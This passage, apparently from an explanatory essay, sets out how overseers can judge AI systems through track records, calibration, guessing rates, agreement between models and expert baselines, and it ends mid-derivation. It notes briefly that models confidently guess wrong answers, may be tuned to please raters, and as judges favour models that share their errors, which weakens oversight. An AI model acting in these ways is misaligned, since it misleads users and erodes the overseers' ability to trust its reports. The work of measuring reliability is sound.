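Once a system is in use, its overseers can count what goes wrong. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes involving injuries than comparable human drivers.

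Waymo made this comparison itself, and most of the room for error is in the estimate of the human crash rate. In published versions, its researchers start from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same cities. They adjust for where Waymo's cars go, since a mile downtown is more dangerous than a mile in a quiet suburb. They also raise the rate because people don't report every crash to the police.

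The company could make each adjustment in its own favor, but an overseer can work out how much this could matter. A reduction of 82% means that Waymo's cars had 18% as many injury crashes as the estimate for human drivers. If that estimate is a third too high, Waymo's cars actually had 24% as many, a reduction of 76%. For Waymo to have no advantage, the estimate would have to be more than five times the true rate. An error that large seems very unlikely on the kinds of road where Waymo did most of its driving.

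Waymo's record over 270 million miles is strong evidence about ordinary city driving, but it provides little evidence of whether the cars understand a roadblock. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A count of injury crashes would miss this incident. Most of the 270 million miles were also on other roads, because Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about a year.

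Forecasting gives novices an even cleaner record. A forecaster has to answer before anybody knows the outcome, so the outcome can't have leaked into an AI system's training data. ForecastBench is one such record, and by July 2026 it showed several AI systems matching superforecasters. An overseer can also keep her own record. For example, a clinic manager could ask a system every Monday how many patients will miss their appointments that week, write its answer next to her own guess, and compare both with the attendance sheet on Friday.

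A non-expert judging an AI system by its predictions has to write them all down in advance, because a selected record can easily mislead. In an old fraud, a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to those who got the correct prediction, and again splits them in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh.

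Forecasting questions cover wars, elections and prices, so a good forecasting record is evidence of broader competence than a proof is. But most of these questions are about what will happen, while decision-makers usually want to know what would happen if they acted differently. A system might predict next year's unemployment rate very well because it tends to be close to this year's, yet be unable to predict how a tax cut would change it.

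### What a perfect record allows

A system that has handled 3,000 cases without a serious failure may still fail occasionally. If it fails independently with probability *p* in each case, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *n* at 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect record over 3,000 cases is therefore just enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher, but it can't rule out lower rates.

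If an AI system handles 3,000 cases without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. This follows from what statisticians call the rule of three, which says that after *n* cases without a failure, the highest rate that can't be ruled out with 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. (Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a health service that used the system for 200,000 patients a year could expect about 200 serious failures. If its doctors fail in 1 case in 2,000, the perfect record doesn't show that the system is better than they are. That would take at least 6,000 cases without a failure.

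The rule of three explains why Waymo's injury figures are more useful than a count of deaths would be. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. If a driverless fleet covered 270 million miles without a death, the rule would still allow a rate as high as 3/270 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so even a perfect record would barely distinguish the fleet from an average driver. Injuries are far more common, so a difference shows up after fewer miles. Using injuries to judge the risk of death assumes that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths. This is plausible for cars, but similar assumptions are less plausible elsewhere. For example, a chatbot that makes fewer spelling mistakes may be just as likely to recommend a fatal dose.

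The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and that future cases will be like past ones. Neither assumption is safe with software. If a fault appears only when a hospital changes its scanner, 3,000 cases from the old scanner will not reveal it, and the system may be wrong about every patient from the day of the change.

### Late, disputed and hidden outcomes

The Swedish trial began recruiting in 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in 2026. It will take many more years to find out whether the women live longer. If a developer releases a new model every six months and an outcome takes five years to measure, the results describe a system ten versions old. For slow outcomes, an overseer has to choose between evidence about an old system and quicker, less direct evidence about the new one.

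Waiting for outcomes doesn't help when experts disagree about what happened. Levy gives the example of COVID lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the disease but also did economic and psychological harm. Researchers still disagree about how many people died because of the 2008 recession, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. One estimate is more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, while other research suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. If an AI system had recommended a policy in 2008, researchers would still be disputing whether its advice was good.

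Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the results needed to judge them. Levy points out that when your new brake pads work well, you learn that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether you needed them, since the old pads might have lasted another year. Lenders have the same difficulty, because they find out whether people repay only if they lend to them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label.

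In an invented example, a bank's officers decided which of 1,000 applicants would get loans, and the bank later asked an AI system which loans it would have approved.

| | Officers approved | Officers refused |
|---|---|---|
| AI would approve | 500 loans, 15 defaults | 100 applicants, outcome unknown |
| AI would refuse | 100 loans, 15 defaults | 300 applicants, outcome unknown |

Of the officers' 600 loans, 30 went bad, which is 5%. Of the 500 that the AI would also have approved, 15 went bad, which is 3%. This lower rate doesn't show that the AI is better, because the AI would have approved 600 loans too. The officers rejected the other 100 applicants, so nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. If *d* is the share who would have, the AI's total is 15 + 100*d* defaults, which is fewer than the officers' 30 only if *d* is below 15%. The officers met these applicants and may have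 rejected them for reasons that weren't in the file, so *d* could well be higher. A larger sample of past decisions wouldn't help, because it would also lack outcomes for the applicants the officers rejected.

Bail decisions are similar. A court can see whether a defendant it releases commits a crime before trial, but not what a defendant it keeps in jail would have done.

The most direct solution is to approve a random sample of the applicants whom the officers would refuse. A bank can afford to do this, but a court would find it hard to justify releasing dangerous defendants at random. A less risky method relies on some officers being stricter than others. Suppose applicants are assigned to officers at random, and of every 1,000 applicants a lenient officer approves 700 and a strict one approves 600. The AI then reviews the lenient officer's 700 and refuses the 100 that look riskiest. The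 AI and the strict officer have now each approved 600 people from similar groups, and the bank knows whether each of them repaid. The comparison is fair, but it tests the AI only on people whom the lenient officer approved.

### Would a clear record have ended the dispute already?

Levy objects to track records mainly because they are least available when novices most need them. He argues that a dispute doesn't last when the record is clear enough for anyone to read: "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now". So if a novice still doesn't know whom to believe, there is probably no clear record that can settle the dispute. This objection is part of Levy's wider argument that novices can come to trust new people and claims only by extending trust they already have.

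Levy's description fits arguments about lockdowns well. It also partly fits ETH, since two days after the announcement Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". But the checkable result ended that argument, even though most researchers in the field had not had time to read the proof. Levy looks at the disputes that remain, which are bound to be the ones that records couldn't settle, so they are a biased sample for judging how often records settle disputes.

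The word "already" also implies that people have had time to look. Disputes about climate change have gone on for decades, but a claim about an AI system may be a week old. An overseer who checked the forecasting record when GPT-4.5 was the best model would have correctly concluded that superforecasters were better. By July 2026 that conclusion was out of date, which she could have learned by checking the record again.

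Levy's objection is stronger for uses that a system's record barely covers or doesn't cover at all. Waymo's figures leave little room for dispute about injuries on city streets, so people now argue about freeways. The mammography trial provides good evidence for replacing some second readings with AI, and the harder question now is whether AI could replace the first. An overseer who wants to use AI for something that no trial or record covers will find people with good credentials on both sides, and she can't use past outcomes to judge who is right.

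## Stated confidence and users' impressions

An overseer who has good records of a system's past results knows how often it is right, but she still has to decide whether to rely on it in each case. Many systems attach a confidence to each answer, such as "melanoma, 90%". If those numbers are accurate, she can follow the system when its confidence is high and use her own judgment when it is low.

Calibration is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, it rains on about 40 of them.

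### Measuring calibration

Researchers measure calibration by grouping a system's answers by stated confidence, then comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *n* is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

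The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The error scores that separated superforecasters from GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench were Brier scores, adjusted for how hard the questions were. (Some researchers add up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score, so it is worth checking which version a developer used.)

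A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing. Here are four forecasters of an event that happens half the time:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, and the event happens at those rates | 0 | 0.09 |
| Says 99% or 1%, when the true rates are 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0.098 |
| Says 10% when the true rate is 90%, and 90% when it is 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 |

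The first forecaster scores 0.25 because every forecast is off by 0.5, and 0.5² = 0.25. The second is off by 0.1 nine times in ten and by 0.9 otherwise, so the second forecaster's score is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score combines calibration with a second property called resolution, which is how well a forecaster separates the cases where the event is likely from those where it isn't. If the event happens at an overall rate *b*, then

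Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + miscalibration − resolution.

Here *b*(1 − *b*) is 0.25, and miscalibration is like the ECE but averages squared gaps. Resolution is the average squared distance between the event's rate in each group and its overall rate. The first forecaster's resolution is 0. The other three have a resolution of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16, so they are equally good at telling the cases apart and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Even the last one would be as useful as the second to somebody who knew to reverse its forecasts.

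Developers can also improve a system's calibration without making it more competent. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia, then adjusted its probabilities to match how often it had rained on earlier days with similar forecasts. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.089 to 0.008, but the share of days it got right barely changed, from 79.5% to 79.7%.

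### Deciding when to follow the system

Suppose an overseer working alone gets 80% of cases right, whether they are easy or hard for the system. The system is right 95% of the time on half of the cases and 60% of the time on the other half, which averages 77.5%. What she gains from it depends on the confidence it reports:

- If it reports 95% on the first half and 60% on the second, she can follow it on the first half and use her own judgement on the second. She then gets 87.5% right.
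- If it reports 77.5% every time, it is still calibrated, but she never has a reason to follow it and stays at 80%.
- If it reports 99% and 90%, she follows it everywhere and drops to 77.5%.

The system gives the same answers in each case. Its stated confidence lacks resolution in the second case and calibration in the third, so she needs both resolution and calibration. Real systems' stated confidence often lacks resolution, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini.

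Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence in some groups of cases. The diagnostic system in the earlier invented example was right 93.3% of the time overall but only 60% of the time with unusual patients. If it reported 93% confidence for every patient, its overall calibration would be almost perfect, but it would be badly overconfident about the unusual patients, who are the most likely to need a second opinion.

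Both formulas require knowing what happened or which answers were right, so a novice cannot check calibration from the confidences alone. She also needs many known answers. If a system is right 80% of the time, its score on 20 answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points, so she could easily see 18 correct answers and wrongly conclude that its 90% confidence was accurate. A system that is calibrated on one kind of case also may not be on another.

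### How often leading models guess

Chatbots often give no percentage at all, but they can decline to answer. Artificial Analysis tests this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals).

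Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still be bad at indicating when it doesn't have the answer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of only 4%, according to Huxiu's Chinese news article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, had a rate of 11%.

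The difference matters a lot to someone who can't check the answers. Suppose two systems each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, the first guesses wrongly on 59% and the second on 4%, and each declines to answer the rest. The first therefore gives about 24 wrong answers and the second about 2, so 72% of the first system's answers are right, compared with 97% of the second's.

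A low guessing rate isn't evidence of competence, however. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%. The rate also covers a different set of questions for each model, because it counts only those the model didn't answer correctly. If a strong model fails 30 questions out of 100 and guesses on 18 of them, its rate is 60%. A weak one that fails 80 and guesses on 32 has a rate of 40%, but gives almost twice as many wrong answers.

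Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index that it says rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. An overseer can combine this index with the accuracy score to work out how often a model is right when it answers, which is what she most needs to know. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and scored 43 on the index. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got 24% wrong and declined 9%, so it was right on about 74% of the questions it answered (67 of every 91).

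The guessing rate measures how readily a model declines to answer. That is useful to know, but it isn't calibration in the strict sense, because the test doesn't compare stated probabilities with how often the answers are right. A model that answered every question, marked its guesses "20% confident" and got a fifth of them right would be perfectly calibrated on those guesses, but its guessing rate would be 100% because it never declined. The rate also doesn't show whether a model's "I'm fairly sure" means 60% or 95%.

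It can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. A user who had learned to distrust the older model's answers would have had to reassess how far to trust the newer model's.

### Learning to read a system's confidence

People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence if they find out afterwards whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right about which colour had the most dots in a one-second animation. They deliberately made the participants novices by using the same number of dots for each colour, which left only the AI's stated confidence to go on. After each of 50 trials, participants learned whether they had judged the AI correctly, and they earned a cent if they had.

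The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence:

| AI's stated confidence | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Inverted (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, the best strategy was to believe it only when its confidence was above 75%. Participants learned to do this in a session that typically took nine minutes. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

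Participants found inverted confidence much harder to interpret. They started out less accurate than chance because they took high confidence as a sign that the AI was right, as nearly everyone does. Some learned to reverse this interpretation, but 44% still got no more than 60% of their judgements right over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

This is encouraging, but the task was easier than real life. Li and Steyvers made the AI's confidence so informative that someone who knew the best cut-off would have judged 97% of its answers correctly. The distortion also stayed the same for all 50 trials, and the feedback was immediate. A doctor who learns months later that an AI's diagnosis was wrong may not remember how confident the AI was.

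People may also fail to notice a smaller distortion. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people their network's rain forecasts, some with the original probabilities and others with corrected versions. For each of 20 days, participants said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, saw whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the system. In a second experiment, 175 people did much the same with forecasts of whether borrowers would repay loans.

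Calibrating the probabilities had almost no effect on trust or decisions. This isn't very surprising, since the correction to the rain forecasts averaged about 9 percentage points and nobody can reliably detect an error that size from 20 outcomes. Participants did notice when the outcomes were unrelated to the forecasts, and gave that version the lowest trust ratings.

A further adjustment, for the way people misread probabilities, did make their decisions follow the forecasts more closely. If people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system reports 90% when its estimate is 80%. This may help a couple planning an outdoor wedding, but it deliberately miscalibrates the stated numbers, and an overseer who compared them with the weather would conclude that the system was overconfident. The experiment also measured only how closely people followed the forecasts, not whether they decided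 well.

### When nobody reveals the answers

An overseer often never learns whether the system was right. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 418 British adults in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a second score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimators won a bonus. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses but did not show them to participants.

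Ventura and colleagues expected the ratings to move closer to the AI's real performance with experience, but found no evidence that they did. This doesn't show that people can't learn without answers, because the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case did not give reliable results. Participants also had 15 cases to learn from rather than 50, and judging skin lesions is harder than reading one number. Still, more cases would probably have taught them little, since nobody told them which predictions were wrong.

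Warning people in advance helped only a little. Some participants learned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the lesion was the same. This warning was the only introduction that affected how well ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance, and its effect was inconsistent. Examples of the AI doing well or badly made hardly any difference.

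Users' impressions can also change when the system hasn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed a system whose accuracy stayed constant. They thought it became less accurate over time when the task was to locate objects in photographs, and more accurate when the task was to identify the topic of a text.

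In the photograph task, people who had to correct the system's boxes by hand also rated the system's accuracy lower than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Perhaps a mistake seems bigger to someone who has had to fix it. Participants needed no expertise to spot these errors, since anyone can see whether a box is around a dog. They still formed the wrong overall impression, which a simple tally would have prevented.

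### Cues that mislead

When people have no answers to compare, they judge an answer by how it sounds. This works fairly well between humans, because it is hard to talk fluently and at length about kidney disease without having studied it. A language model can write four fluent paragraphs about kidney disease whether or not it has the facts right, so fluency and length are much weaker evidence. If developers have tuned a model to please raters, its convincing style may come partly from that tuning.

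An overseer can work out what a cue is worth by comparing how often it comes with right answers and with wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time and writes "definitely" in 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer containing "definitely" is right is

(0.75 × 0.80) / (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 77%,

which is hardly better than the 75% she started with. Now suppose it writes "I may be mistaken" in 5% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. By the same calculation, an answer with that phrase has only a 33% chance of being right. For this system, the rare hedge is far more informative than the confident wording, but she can't find that out without a batch of known answers.

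Visible reasoning is a newer cue. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users may see these steps or a summary from a smaller model. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this display encourages people to defer to AI systems for bad reasons. Because the steps look like human thinking, users come to see the system as something that reasons. That alone does not make them defer, since they wouldn't ask most people, who can also reason, to calculate a drug dose. But many users also believe that machines are more precise and objective than people. Together, the two beliefs make the system seem like a superior mind, and users then assume that if it does one task well, it will do others well too.

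Lack and colleagues argue this point rather than test it, but they cite experiments that support parts of it. In one, some participants saw an AI's explanation contradict known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, explanations written by language models made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice about skin conditions, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it. There is also evidence that an apparent explanation can raise trust even when its content is random.

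Lack and colleagues also recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This seems too strong. A nurse who sees that the model's reasoning uses a weight of 90 kilograms, when the patient's chart has 60, has caught an error that the final dose might not have revealed. Reasons are most useful when they contain something the reader can check. The mere presence of reasons, or the number of steps in them, is poor evidence that the answer is right.

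Their comparison with a washing machine is more helpful. If the machine shows a finish time of 3:40 but regularly finishes at 4:00, its owner soon learns to add 20 minutes. Chatbot users could often check a chatbot's statements too, but they seldom do. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source. Those users read many answers but rarely find out whether they were right.

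### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even experts can misjudge how much an AI system helps them. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

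The slowdown finding is out of date, since the developers used tools from early 2025. In February 2026 METR reported early results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

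The mistaken impression of 2025 is still instructive. The participants weren't novices in programming, and time is easy to measure, but they were judging it from memory. They also never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long it would have taken without it. An overseer who asks herself whether a system has improved her decisions has to make the same kind of guess. The follow-up shows that conviction can make the answer harder to find, because people who are sure that AI helps stop doing the work without it and so lose the comparison they need.

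### What personal experience can show

A user who works with a system every day learns much that she couldn't learn from any benchmark, such as whether it follows her instructions and which of her tasks it handles badly. But she can count only the mistakes she notices. Suppose she tries two systems on 200 questions each. The first makes 10 obvious mistakes, and she notices them all. The second makes 20, but 15 are too subtle for her, so she notices only 5. She will think the second system makes half as many mistakes as the first, when it makes twice as many. More practice with the two systems wouldn't correct this, but having a specialist check a random sample of each system's answers could.

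By checking a system's answers, a user can refute a claim of reliability more easily than she can confirm it. Suppose the system reports 99% confidence in each of 20 answers that she can check, and 3 of them are wrong. If the 99% were accurate and the errors were independent, only about 1 in 1,000 such batches would contain 3 or more errors, so she has good reason to stop believing the number. If all 20 are right, the system's error rate could still be as high as about one in seven, by the rule of three. The answers she can check are probably also the easier ones, so a perfect score on them is even weaker evidence about the questions she needs help with.

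## Agreement and consistency when there is no answer key

An overseer who can't tell whether an answer is right can still ask someone else and see whether the two answers match, as patients do when they get a second opinion. How much the second opinion adds depends on how the second adviser reached it, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it adds nothing.

### What a second believer adds

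Let H be a claim such as "this mole is malignant", and suppose an adviser X believes it. The strength of this evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable X's belief is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false).

If X is right about 80% of moles of either kind, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A patient who began at even odds should now put the odds of H at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

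When a second adviser, Y, also believes H, the ratio for the two beliefs together is the ratio for X multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false).

Y therefore strengthens the case only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Here are four ways Y might form the belief:

| How Y forms the belief | Agrees with X if H is true | Agrees with X if H is false | Combined ratio | Probability of H |
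|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the mole alone, and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |
| Examines it after hearing X's opinion | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Repeats X's opinion nine times in ten, true or not | 90% | 90% | 4 | 80% |
| Always repeats X's opinion | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |

The last row is Goldman's case of a guru with a blind follower. Even a thousand such followers would leave the ratio at 4. Goldman calls Y in the third row a "non-discriminating reflector", who sometimes disagrees with X but is no more likely to do so when X is wrong than when X is right.

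In the first row, X and Y are conditionally independent, which means that if you already know the truth, learning one adviser's answer doesn't help you predict the other's. They will still agree often, because both are responding to the same mole. Goldman doesn't require full independence. If Y listens to X's reasons, looks for flaws that X missed and finds none, Y's agreement still adds some evidence.

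When experts disagree, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. For example, Goldman says a novice shouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists. He assumes the novice knows roughly how each group forms its beliefs, but he accepts that novices often have little justification for their views about this. In that case, they can't work out how much the numbers should count.

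Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about dependent believers is not always true, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. Followers can count as evidence in at least one way. Suppose 100 students watch two rival doctors at work, each student privately chooses one to follow, and 80 choose the same doctor. From then on they repeat her diagnoses exactly, so they know nothing about your mole that she doesn't. But their choice is evidence that she is the better doctor, so it should raise your estimate of her reliability unless you already know how reliable she is.

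Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades. If the first two diners to arrive on a street choose the same restaurant, the third may sensibly ignore her own guidebook and follow them, and so may everyone after her. The full restaurant then reflects only what the first two diners knew.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Different language models can make the same mistakes because they may have learned from much the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know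 Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question on a Colombian law test chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Some of these matches probably come from questions with one very tempting wrong option, which would fool people too, and a few may come from wrong reference answers. But better models share more of their errors. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that excludes the agreement two models would have just because both are accurate.

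A standard formula from survey sampling converts shared errors into an effective number of voters. If *m* models have an average correlation of *r* between their errors (0 if the errors are independent, 1 if the models always fail on the same questions), the effective number is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Averaging *m* independent votes divides their random variation by *m*, but a correlation of *r* between the votes multiplies the result by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, so *m* correlated votes count as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 1/*r*, which is about 1.7.

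Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to panels of models that chose the better of two replies. One panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and some others used much smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Panel | Voters | Average correlation | Effective voters |
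|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Having more effective voters doesn't guarantee better answers. The eleven-model panel had more than twice as many effective voters as GPT, Claude and Grok, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5% versus 93.3%) because the small models were much less accurate. On Colombian law, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. An overseer who already knows which model is best may get better answers by using it alone.

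Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models both accepted a false claim, using two methods to infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two models can both be wrong because their errors are correlated or because each makes many errors. An overseer may therefore gain more from a more accurate second model than from one made by a different company.

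Even in a very large panel, every model can fail on the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The estimate based on correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%. Such correlations are not enough to determine how often all the models fail at once, so an overseer who has only pairwise data should expect to underestimate that rate.

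Agreement between models is still informative. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and on those they matched the majority of 100 human readers 91% of the time. When any model dissented, the panel's vote matched the human majority 63% of the time. That gap is large enough to help an overseer decide which answers to check first. But the models' errors were not independent. If they had been, a unanimous panel would have been wrong on about one in 5,000 questions rather than one in 11.

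Asking the same model again is a weaker test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which students put each question to a model 50 times. For most of the GPQA science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, but 48% of these stable answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer models get more of these questions right, but a model that has learned something false may still repeat it 50 times.

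### Why experts' answers set a ceiling

Overseers often compare an AI system with a human expert rather than with other models. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the expert is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76 | 19 |
| AI wrong | 4 | 1 |

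The AI and the expert agree on 77 questions, the 76 that both get right and the one that both get wrong. If the overseer treats the expert's answers as the answer key, the AI scores 77%, and she will conclude that it is worse than the expert, who scores 100% by definition. A system that copied the expert's answers, including the 20 mistakes, would also score 100%.

The expert's mistakes cap the score, as wrong reference answers do in a benchmark, so a perfect AI would get only 80%. The score also understates progress below the cap, since an AI that improved from 95% to 100% accuracy would gain only three points.

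The ceiling also applies when an AI system does the marking. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, and each marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A marker can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Goel and colleagues found that markers also favoured models that made similar mistakes to their own. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

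Whether the ceiling matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes AI judges that developers adjust to match experts' labels, until agreement no longer improves or is about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. This is sensible if the aim is to apply the experts' standards to thousands of news reports. But it can't show that an AI judge is better than the experts, because the method counts the judge as wrong wherever the two differ.

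*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar bar for AI judges that would grade a dental hygiene coach. A judge should agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In the example above, two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. The AI agrees with each of them on 77%, and this higher agreement makes it possible to detect that the AI is better.

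### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

If two parties answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies *p* and *q* and independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is *a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = 2*a* − 1.

The quantity 2*p* − 1 measures how much better than guessing somebody is. It is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for someone who is always right. Call it their edge. With one AI and two experts, the three agreement rates give three equations:

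- AI's edge × first expert's edge = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54
- AI's edge × second expert's edge = 2 × 0.77 − 1 = 0.54
- First expert's edge × second expert's edge = 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36

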